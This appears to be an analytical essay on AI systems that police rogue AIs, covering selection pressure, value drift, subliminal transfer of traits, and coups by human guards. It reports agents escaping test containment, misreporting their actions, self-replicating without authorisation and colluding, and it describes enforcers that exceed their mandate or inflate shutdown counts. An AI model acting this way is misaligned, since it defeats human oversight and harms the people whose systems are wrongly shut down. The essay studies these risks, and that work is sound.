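# Value drift and power accumulation in populations of AI enforcers

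## AI systems that police other AI systems

An AI enforcer is an AI system tasked with detecting, containing or shutting down other AI systems. The usual target is a rogue AI, which runs or copies itself outside the control of any authorised person. An example would be a program that has escaped a laboratory's test environment and now runs on outside servers without permission. Companies already sell early tools of this kind, and some researchers have proposed using far more enforcers as a standing defence if rogue AIs become common.

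AI enforcers could become dangerous themselves. An enforcer that can stop a powerful AI system is itself powerful, and its makers will repeatedly replace it with new versions. Over many versions, enforcers might grow more ruthless, take more resources or attack a wider range of targets. There is little direct evidence on populations of AI enforcers. Most of the relevant work consists of experiments on other kinds of AI system, formal models, and analogies with animals, cells and human institutions.

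The main argument for AI enforcers is that they can respond faster than people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a scenario, which he labels speculative, where AI systems copy and edit their own code perhaps hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that several generations pass within minutes. The figures are illustrative, but an outbreak that lasted only minutes could be over before a human security team responded, especially at night.

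Nouri's *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a similar case from policy. Export controls and ethical pledges, he argues, cannot keep up with a technology that is easy to copy and spreads quickly online. He wants governments to fund "defensive AI", models that learn what normal activity on a system looks like, flag departures from it and contain the threat before a human notices. His precedents are the models banks use to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds and similar ones email providers use to catch phishing. These show that automated guards can be fast at a narrow task where mistakes are easy to undo, since a bank that wrongly blocks a card can unblock it the next day. They are much weaker evidence about guards that must hunt a capable opponent across other people's machines.

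By September 2026 the argument had reached technology executives. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, while companies had publicly disclosed dozens. It also reported that hackers and rogue agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools) were moving too fast for humans to respond without AI. One executive quoted in the article argued that people cannot list in advance everything a capable system might try. He or she compared this to a parent who, to keep a teenager in at night, forbids using the doors, garage and windows but does not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. The executives therefore want AI to help write the rules and catch whatever the rules miss.

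An AI enforcer that acts before people notice a threat also acts before they can object. A human can then review its decision only after the target has gone offline, a drawback that advocates of fast enforcement tend to overlook.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks extends the idea from single guard programs to a whole society of them. He starts from the claim that giving each AI system a good goal is not enough once there are many of them. Their goals may clash, and even systems whose goals agree may together produce an outcome that none of them aimed at, much as fishers who each want a living can deplete a fishery. He expects that a large group of AI agents, left alone, would end up in something like the lawless state of nature that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described.

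Hendrycks's remedy, also named after Hobbes, is an "AI Leviathan". Many cooperating AI agents delegate some of their power to a collective in exchange for protection and order, and the collective stops any member or outsider that tries to exploit the rest. Humans would help set up the collective and belong to it. The agents need only be able to cooperate against one that is seizing too much control, even if their goals differ. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for this cooperation early. He points out that the internet's designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and that decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Incentives and regulation might keep a malicious AI from arising, but he considers a Leviathan the best protection against one that already exists.

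The idea of using AI systems to police other AI systems is modeled on a theory about human groups. Among capuchin monkeys and many other species, the strongest male tops a strict hierarchy, eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans escaped this arrangement, at least in part, through a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the weaker members of a group band together to hold down anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons helped, because a small person with a weapon can defeat a large one. On this account, most people still want to rule but settle for equality when they cannot.

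The AI Leviathan rests on an analogy, with no experiment or formal model to support it. The strength of the analogy depends on how closely the two cases match. Boehm's mechanism seems to need at least rough equality of strength, so that a coalition can beat any individual, and some way for the weak to hurt the strong. Hendrycks doubts that either condition holds for AI.

A Leviathan, a coalition of agents that restrains any one of them, works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. Wealth and power often follow long-tailed distributions, in which a few holders have most of the total; Hendrycks cites the estimate that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of humanity. If computing power and access are distributed the same way among AI systems, a coalition of the rest is weak, and it is useless if one system is stronger than all the others combined.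 Weapons may not make up for this weakness, because a robust AI system with copies in many places may have no equivalent of the vulnerable body that a spear or a pistol can reach.

Collusion worries Hendrycks more. The channels that let AI systems cooperate against a rogue would also let them cooperate against people, which he calls a catastrophic outcome. He concludes that an AI Leviathan cannot be fully independent of humans, but admits it is hard to say what would keep the two together, since humans have little to offer advanced AI systems. He cites coral reefs as an example of a lasting but unequal partnership. Algae inside the coral give it as much as 90% of the organic material they make from sunlight, and receive shelter and chemical supplies in return. Designers could try to copy this by making AI systems depend on human wellbeing to function, but Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure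 to eventually produce systems that get around this artificial dependence.

A Leviathan also replaces the risk from one bad agent with the risk that the whole arrangement fails at once. Hendrycks claims only that a group of AI systems with differing goals is plausibly the safer option. His concessions are in tension with the rest of his paper, which argues that selection tends to favour selfish AI systems. The Leviathan's own members would be AI systems, and he gives no strong reason why they should be exempt from this tendency.

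### Products and incidents in 2026

At the end of 2026, the AI systems that policed other AI systems were security products, most of them only a few months old, and none was anything like a Leviathan.

The chip maker NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. NVIDIA (2026) justified the launch by citing reports from several leading AI laboratories that agents had escaped containment during tests and that some had misreported what they did. The platform has two layers. The first, OpenShell, is an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) and keeps the rules on what the agent may do separate from the agent. The second, Sentry, runs on a different chip.

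That separation is central to the design. In the reference system, the agent works on one processor, and the chip that hosts Sentry sits on the only route between that processor and the AI model the agent depends on. According to a technical post from October (NVIDIA, 2026), a gateway inspects traffic in both directions while another component reads the memory of the agent's running environment, so Sentry does not have to rely on what the agent reports about itself. If the agent breaks a rule, the chip can cut it off. According to NVIDIA's product page, Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds. These descriptions come from the vendor, not from an independent trial.

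Sentry may only partly count as an AI enforcer, since much of it is conventional software that applies written rules. According to a machine-written summary at the top of the October post, it also uses specialised AI models to classify the agents' messages and detect changes in behaviour. By 1 December, NVIDIA was also describing security platforms with custom models that "classify and govern agent behavior", and it named CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare among the companies running such models on its hardware. The judgement is moving from fixed rules towards AI, but people still set the limits. *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents* (Kitson, 2026) notes that each organisation sets the boundaries on its agents' access, and that the platform isolates any agent that exceeds them.

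Microsoft's version is closer to an AI system that watches other AI systems. In July the company introduced Project Perception. According to Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), one team of agents simulates attacks on a customer's systems, another detects and sorts threats, and a third repairs the weaknesses. In October Microsoft added Guardian Agents, which MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026) describes as a monitor for AI systems inside a business's network. The features announced that month assess the risk each agent poses. They can also block an agent from making changes, shut it down, or require a human to step in, according to Bishop's *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (2026).

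Microsoft's reasons for distrusting AI agents also apply to the AI guardians it proposes to watch them, if those guardians run on the same kind of model. *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells* (Neely, 2026) quotes the company's security chief, Hayete Gallot, as writing that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin, because their developers train them to complete tasks and not to exercise an organisation's judgement. Neely, a consultant, observes that Microsoft sells the guardians and so profits from the fear its announcement creates. He thinks a customer should first settle who holds the stop button, and whether that person answers to the customer or to the supplier.

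The third case is an investigation. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it assess the attack. According to Bomey and Sabin, the company ran into the safety restrictions of American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which limits its answers to some cybersecurity requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. The episode shows, on a small scale, the trade-off between making an AI enforcer capable and making it safe. It is also a very mild form of enforcement, because the model examined an attack and the account doesn't mention it shutting anything down.

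All three cases involve supervised tools. People chose them, assigned them a problem and kept the authority to decide what happened next. When Project Perception appeared in July, Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, found that its value lay in autonomous action, where Microsoft was keeping a human in the loop "for now". Members of a self-sustaining population of enforcers would instead copy themselves, obtain their own computing power or help to produce their own successors. Neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft describes a product that does any of this. Experience with the tools of 2026 can therefore show whether AI can catch a misbehaving agent, but not yet what happens to the enforcers themselves over fifty versions.

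### Who guards the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves, meaning the men whom husbands set to watch their wives. People have since asked the same question about police forces, armies and secret services. Hendrycks makes a related point, that laws have little effect if the people responsible for enforcing them break them. Human institutions usually address this problem by dividing authority. Neely gives the example of auditors, who are independent of the firms they audit. Similarly, no bank lets its trading desk keep the only copy of the risk model.

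The usual way to keep enforcers in check is to have others watch them, but this is difficult when the enforcers are AI systems. If a second tier of AI systems watches the first, the second tier needs watching too. Human watchers solve that problem, but they bring back the slowness that AI enforcers were supposed to remove. How serious this dilemma is depends on how the enforcers would go wrong, and the terms for those failures need to be used carefully.

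An enforcer's mandate is the set of targets, methods and powers that humans have authorised it to use. For example, a company might give an enforcer a narrow mandate to find unregistered agents on the company's servers and cut off their network access. Value drift is a gradual change in the aims that a system, or a series of systems, pursues in practice. If the tenth version of this enforcer also cuts off registered agents for behaving oddly, and nobody asked it to, its aims have drifted and it has exceeded its mandate. Power accumulation is growth in the computing power, access, money or authority that enforcers hold. This can happen without misconduct. The company may double the enforcer's share of its chips because there are twice as many agents to watch.

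NVIDIA uses the term "agent drift" for a different problem, in which a single agent strays from its operator's instructions because of an ambiguous prompt, a bug, a missing tool or a very long task (Abinaya, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*). An operator can correct this by restarting the agent. Value drift, as discussed here, can pass down a lineage, so restarting the latest version would not remove it. A lineage is a line of AI systems in which each version takes its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, code or instructions partly from an earlier one.

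Enforcers could become the threat by four routes:

- Selection among variants: if people keep, copy or deploy some enforcers more than others, whatever traits got those enforcers chosen will become more common, including traits that nobody wanted.
- Training on a bad score: if developers reward enforcers for a number such as systems shut down per month, the enforcers may learn to raise the number by shutting down harmless systems.
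- Escalation against an adapting opponent: as rogue AI systems change to avoid capture, each new version of the enforcers may need harsher methods and deeper access to catch them.
- A goal of prevention with no natural stopping point: an enforcer with the task of making sure that no rogue AI ever appears can always reduce the risk a little more by watching more machines and more people.

The routes can operate at the same time, but they do not all involve value drift. Selection and bad scores change what enforcers aim at, possibly without anyone noticing. Escalation can proceed with human approval at every step, and Nouri, who favours defensive AI, expects the race between attackers and defenders never to end. The last route requires no change in the enforcer, because the fault lies in the task people originally gave it. Replacing an enforcer with a clean copy of the original might fix drift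 caused by selection or bad scores, but if the original task was at fault, the copy would repeat the problem.

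## Whether enforcers that cannot copy themselves are subject to selection

An enforcer that copied itself from server to server would clearly be subject to selection. It is less clear whether selection applies in the ordinary case, where a company trains an enforcer, runs it for some months and replaces it, and the enforcer cannot make another.

Most of the literature starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, an article for the journal *Philosophical Studies*, give his wording, which comes to this:

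- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

None of these conditions depends on who does the copying. Hendrycks, who uses the same list, stresses that heredity (he calls it retention) needs only some resemblance between one version and the next. In his example, web browsers did not copy themselves, but users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with newer sites, and rivals imitated Chrome. Microsoft's current browser, Edge, is built on the same technology as Chrome.

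*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* is stricter, arguing that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help. That may be right for machines evolving on their own, but it is too strict for enforcers, because the worry is that human choices will change them. A company that tests five enforcers, keeps two and builds next year's models from them has met all three of Lewontin's conditions, provided the new models resemble the two it kept.

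### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates two ways in which the average of a trait can change between generations:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, w is the number of successors the parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. The covariance of w and z, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more successors. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's successors minus the parent's own value, and E(wΔz) is the average of wΔz over all parents. The first term measures selection and the second measures transmission.

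Suppose a company runs two enforcers and measures each one's aggressiveness, z, as the share of doubtful cases in which it shuts the target down. One scores 0.2 and the other 0.4, so the mean is 0.3. The company makes one copy of the milder enforcer and three of the harsher one, so the mean number of copies, w̄, is 2. The covariance of w and z is the mean of the products wz, (0.2 + 1.2)/2 = 0.7, minus the product of the means, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Dividing this covariance of 0.1 by w̄ gives a selection term of 0.05. If the copies are exactly as aggressive as their parents, Δz is zero for both parents and the mean rises to 0.35.

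If the company instead retrains all four successors from the same base model until each scores 0.30, the milder enforcer's one successor scores 0.1 above its parent, and the harsher enforcer's three score 0.1 below theirs. E(wΔz) is (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1, so the transmission term is −0.05. The mean stays at 0.30, even though the company still favours the harsher enforcer three to one.

Two further cases are easy to work out in the same way:

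| How the company makes the successors | Selection term | Transmission term | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copies, one and three | +0.05 | 0 | 0.35 |
| One and three, each keeping half its parent's distance from 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.025 | 0.325 |
| One and three, all retrained to 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of each, every copy 0.02 harsher than its parent | 0 | +0.02 | 0.32 |

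In the bottom row, nobody prefers either enforcer, so there is no selection, but the mean still rises. At that rate, it would go from 0.30 to 0.50 over ten versions. What successors inherit therefore matters much more than a rule against self-copying, because inheritance determines whether the effects of a preference for harsh enforcers accumulate and whether enforcers can drift without that preference.

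Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, derives a version of the equation for AI lineages. It tracks the share of successors in some failure class, such as agents that copy themselves without permission, instead of an average trait. That share can rise even if no type of parent becomes more likely to produce failures. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of two enforcer designs, and 2% of one design's successors fail, compared with 10% of the other's. The new generation's failure rate will be 6% if the company makes equal numbers of successors from each design, but 8% if it makes three from the worse design for every one from the better.

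Because these are exact identities, they show only how a change divides into selection and transmission once someone has supplied the numbers. They cannot predict that companies will prefer aggressive enforcers. Cadotte's version also uses expected numbers of offspring, so in a fleet of five or ten enforcers the actual shares may differ a good deal by chance.

### Natural selection or breeding

Researchers disagree about whether selection would make AI systems dangerous. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He imagines one AI agent whose rule is never to break the law and another whose rule is not to get caught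 breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better, and agents like it will spread.

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows, because the conditions are a bare minimum and a process can satisfy them to different degrees. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals replicate, how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than accident, and how smoothly fitness varies with small changes in design. Textbook natural selection occupies one region of this space. Most computer viruses fall outside that region because they spread at different rates but do not mutate.

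AI development also differs from textbook natural selection. Developers take ideas from competitors, so a system can descend from several lineages, and a new version may be a large change designed from scratch. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effects.

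This is a good objection to the step from "selection" to "selfishness", but it is less reassuring about enforcers. The Price equation allows for large leaps, and its extensions can handle several parents. Foresight changes the covariance because people can decide which traits to copy, so much depends on what those people want.

Boudry and Friederich argue that people who select AI systems may well want docility, obedience and non-aggression, as farmers do in livestock, and they call this process domestication. A Human Progress article that makes the same argument treats human control over reproduction as the mark of a domestic animal and notes that breeders select ruthlessly against dogs that attack people. It also mentions pit bulls and rottweilers, which breeders selected for aggression towards other animals. Enforcers are more like these breeds than like dairy cows, because their owners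 want them to be gentle with people and registered programs but relentless with rogue AI. The analogy does not show that selection can keep those two dispositions separate.

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that human control. One of its examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and in which parasites evolved.

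Boudry replied the next month in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He welcomed the distinction, which he saw as close to his own distinction between domestication and blind evolution, and argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Enforcers that cannot copy themselves belong in the breeder scenario, so the parts of the dispute relevant to them are about how breeding could go wrong.

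Müller and colleagues doubt that AI systems have a single breeder. Users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify openly released models, and customers may select for evading filters or for attack in a model that a laboratory bred for docility. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. He argues that thousands of people with different tastes produced the medieval crop varieties and the breeds of dog, and that such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He adds that if criminals breed AI systems for crime, the harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution. That distinction matters to a theory of natural selection, but it would matter much less to someone whose computer was shut down by an over-aggressive enforcer because paying customers liked aggressive enforcers.

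They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which a language model rewrites coding agents and successful agents become parents of further versions. Müller and colleagues think such work is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that the agents reproduce according to their results on two sets of coding problems that people chose. Such a system could produce enforcers without any engineer writing the successor, but this would still be breeding as long as people chose the test.

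Another objection comes from *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. Breeders of plants and animals selected traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may erode that control. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He concludes that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

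The chess example shows that a system can be skilled at a task without resisting control. But an enforcer's skills, unlike a chess program's, are the ones an AI system would need to escape control. An enforcer has to find programs that are hiding, predict how they will avoid shutdown and gain access to the machines they run on. Breeding a better enforcer could therefore make a loss of control more harmful even if it did not make one more likely.

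The exchange moved to PNAS in July, with a commentary by Boudry and a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Their strongest point is that breeders of complex AI systems can evaluate only outward behaviour, the "phenotype", and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but argues that the same was true of all domestication until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia with no knowledge of genetics.

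Such ignorance did limited harm in dog breeding, because one bad dog can bite only a few people. Suppose an enforcer makes a disastrous decision in one case out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 cases would miss the fault about nine times in ten, while a fleet handling a million cases a day would commit it about ten times a day, because every copy has the same fault. Breeders can select against a failure only if they see it. If the fault accompanies something they like, such as quick decisions, they will breed for it without knowing. Müller and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, so the point rests on reasoning about tests and not on an observed case.

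In the July exchange, Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry thinks the principle ignores the benefits lost by forgoing a technology, and cites the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and exploited weaknesses in host computers to copy themselves without authorisation. If so, the technology does not itself prevent enforcers from copying themselves, and their owners have to maintain that restriction.

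Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild. Boudry expects some to get out anyway, and says people will then need "docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones". So his remedy for the ecosystem scenario is a population of enforcers in the breeder scenario. Its effectiveness is limited by how well the breeders can tell what they are breeding.

### What one version passes to the next

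Large AI models do not reproduce biologically. Companies train them centrally, a few at a time, but a new model can inherit much from an old one.

Traits pass from one enforcer to the next most directly through reused weights. If a developer trains last year's enforcer a little further, the new version keeps nearly everything that the further training does not overwrite. In distillation, the developer trains a new model on the old one's outputs, and the new model picks up habits visible in those outputs. Training data can also carry a trait when the developer is not deliberately imitating the old model. If an enforcer wrongly labels a harmless program as rogue, and its records go into the next enforcer's training set, the next enforcer is trained to give the same wrong label.

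Traits can also persist, less obviously, through the training recipe. A company may train its next enforcer from scratch but reuse the design, reward rules and simulated environments, which Hendrycks also counts as retention. Even if no files pass between versions, engineers who admired the old model's decisiveness may adjust the new one until it behaves the same way.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) also consider the parts of an agent outside the model. Prompts, stored memories, tools and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) can all persist when the model changes. For example, a company could install an entirely new model as its enforcer but give it the previous model's notes on whom to suspect. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of these components, reward models and deployment settings.

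A case at OpenAI shows the training-data channel operating in commercial models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. The source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward was meant to encourage good answers but also favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

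The tic then spread beyond that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a loop in which training rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Developers then used the model's answers as training data, which made the tic more frequent again. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, training of GPT-5.5 had already begun by the time OpenAI identified the cause.

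This happened without any goblin-loving model copying itself, and nobody wanted the trait. The effects were trivial, but the case is better evidence than any analogy with dogs because it involves real successive models at a leading company. It may also be unusually easy to detect, since anyone can search for the word "goblin", but no single word would reveal a slightly greater readiness to treat ambiguous programs as hostile.

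The formal model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) suggests that inherited learning matters so much because it can help a population adjust faster when its environment changes. Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. The population grows fastest when the share of members choosing each action matches that action's chance of success. Under "Darwinian" evolution, individuals inherit fixed behaviour, and adjustment can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Under "Lamarckian" evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, so the population can adjust without waiting for a rare type to spread.

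In a third kind, called agent-directed, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, this kind is the fastest, followed by the Lamarckian kind. But if the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner. A company that retrains enforcers on their predecessors' experience is running something like the Lamarckian kind, so their behaviour could change a lot over fifty versions. The model is far simpler than any real enforcer, so it supports the ranking of speeds but not a forecast in years.

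### Subliminal learning

Developers might try to stop bad traits from passing down a lineage by inspecting the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a reason to doubt that this is enough. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
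2. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students often named the teacher's animal, although a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other work has passed on backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) the same way.

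Traits normally transfer from teacher to student only if the two share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transferred between the Qwen and OLMo model families, and concluded that they did not in either direction. For instance, a Qwen student with an OLMo teacher named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training. There may be exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did transfer between models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

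The shared base seems to matter more when it is further into pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested teachers and students taken from different points in pretraining. Transfer was weak when both came from early points and generally grew when either came from a later one.

This complicates the conclusion of the worked example, where retraining every successor from the same base cancelled the effect of selection. That calculation assumed that nothing else passed from the old enforcers to their successors. If the company trains the successors on material that the old enforcers wrote, a hidden trait can pass to them too, and this is most likely when both share a base. Cancelling the effect of selection therefore also requires training data that the old enforcers did not write.

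How much weight this deserves is uncertain, because subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's original weights and learning a small correction to them. The "rank" of the correction sets how complex it can be. In the test of a preference for wolves, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before this training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% after training at rank 512. When the researchers retrained all of the model's weights, subliminal learning disappeared.

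The effect also depended on the setting. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is unstable. Their evidence suggests that a company that fully retrains its enforcers is at less risk from it than one that makes small, cheap updates. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's own models, which Nief and colleagues could not test in the same way because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

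Judges may pass traits on as well. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and an AI judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge had written. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred another animal. Of 48 combinations of model, judge and material, they excluded two as invalid and established that the judge's preference had transferred in 17.

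The shifts were small. For example, a shift within the range Kim and Choi observed changes the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%, and in several combinations the students' actual choices hardly changed. But when they used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, undesirable dispositions appeared in the students' answers. They detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. All the experiments used very small models. If the results hold for larger ones, a new enforcer can inherit dispositions from an old one that grades its training, even if the company deletes every record the old one wrote.

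### Janissaries and Mamluks

The argument so far has focused on controlling inheritance. We can use the Janissaries and the Mamluks to test whether that would be enough, because their masters recruited them from outside so that they would have no family interests to advance. From the fourteenth century the Ottoman sultans filled the Janissary corps largely by taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converting them to Islam and training them for service. For a long time the rules forbade Janissaries to marry. The rulers of Egypt bought Mamluks, at first mostly Turkic boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry.

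Sultan al-Salih Ayyub greatly enlarged the Mamluk corps in the 1240s and died in 1249. His son Turanshah began to promote his own followers over his father's soldiers, and in 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517. They continued to recruit by buying slaves and generally kept their own sons out of the corps, although sons of sultans sometimes inherited the throne.

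The men who killed Turanshah belonged largely to the cohort that his father had bought, so there had been no time for selection to produce more ambitious guards. They were the strongest armed force near the throne, and the new sultan threatened their position. Those conditions were enough, so human guards can seize power without selection over many generations.

The Janissaries' history supports the same conclusion. In 1512, when the corps still recruited mainly through the levy of boys, they helped force Sultan Bayezid II to abdicate in favour of his son Selim. The ban on marriage broke down and the enrolment of sons became common only later in the century. Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622 and helped depose Selim III in 1807, after he had tried to build a modern army alongside them. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

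The Janissaries used the power they already had to win places in the corps for their sons, which gave them still more to defend. The equivalent for AI enforcers would be influence over their own replacement, for example by supplying training data for their successors or grading the candidates. Owners could grant that influence for convenience, even if no enforcer sought it.

The comparison fails partly because evolution had given Mamluks ambition, fear and loyalty to their comrades long before anyone bought them. Boudry denies that present AI systems have any such drives, although he accepts that they can mimic the behaviour of deceptive people. The coups therefore show that guards who already have these motives can stage a coup without further selection, but not that AI enforcers have them.

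Outside recruitment also failed to give either corps a clean start, because older soldiers trained the recruits and passed on the customs and loyalties of the barracks. This resembles distillation more than retraining from an untouched base model. A company could also run an AI enforcer through ten thousand simulated successions before arming it, which a sultan could not do with a recruit.

The two corps are also famous because they seized power or came close to it, so they are weak evidence of how often guards recruited from outside seize power. Popes have recruited the Swiss Guard from abroad since 1506, and it has never deposed a pope.

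## Choosing enforcers by the number of rogue AIs they stop

An owner who breeds enforcers needs to rank them, and the obvious score is the number of systems each one shuts down per month. That number is easy to read from a log, easy to compare across rival products, and easy for customers to understand. Checking whether each target was a rogue AI takes much longer. An investigator may need days to trace who started a program and with what permission, and the shutdown may have destroyed the evidence.

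The count leaves out most of what the owner cares about. Treating a harmless system or person as a rogue AI or its accomplice counts as much as a real catch. Shutting down the program that schedules a hospital's operations counts the same as shutting down a hobbyist's chatbot, even if it hurts bystanders. The count also omits the rogue AIs that the enforcer missed, so 90 shutdowns could be a good result out of 95 rogue AIs or a poor one out of 900. An enforcer that deterred everyone from releasing a rogue AI near it would score zero, while one that let a rogue AI make 40 copies of itself before acting could claim 41 shutdowns.

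Choosing enforcers by the number of rogue AIs they stop is a case of Goodhart's law, often summarized as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. If nobody ranks enforcers by shutdowns, the ones with more shutdowns may well be better at the job. But once the number of copies made of an enforcer depends on its shutdown count, any other way of raising the count also leads to more copies.

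### A careful enforcer and a broad one

Suppose a company runs two variants of an enforcer. In each round the careful variant makes 90 correct shutdowns and 2 wrong ones. The broad variant acts on weaker suspicion and makes 95 correct shutdowns and 60 wrong ones. The company allots copies in proportion to total shutdowns, 92 against 155, so the ratio of broad to careful enforcers grows by a factor of 155/92, or about 1.68, every round. If a tenth of the enforcers are broad at the start, they are the majority after five rounds:

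| Round | Broad share | Correct shutdowns per enforcer | Wrong shutdowns per enforcer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.5 | 7.8 | 98.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 90.8 | 11.1 | 101.9 |
| 2 | 24% | 91.2 | 15.9 | 107.1 |
| 3 | 35% | 91.7 | 22.1 | 113.9 |
| 4 | 47% | 92.4 | 29.4 | 121.8 |
| 5 | 60% | 93.0 | 36.9 | 129.9 |

The company sees its average score rise by 32%. Of the roughly 32 extra shutdowns per enforcer, fewer than three are of rogue AIs and the rest are mistakes. No enforcer has changed its behaviour, so the selection term of the Price equation accounts for the whole increase.

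If the company stopped giving credit for wrong shutdowns, the broad variant would still lead 95 to 90, and it would become the majority after 41 rounds instead of five.

A penalty for wrong shutdowns works better. If the company deducts p points from the total for each one, the careful variant scores 92 − 2p and the broad one 155 − 60p. The careful variant scores higher whenever p is above 63/58, or about 1.09. With a penalty of 2, the scores are 88 and 35, and the broad variant's share falls from 10% to about 4% after one round and 2% after two.

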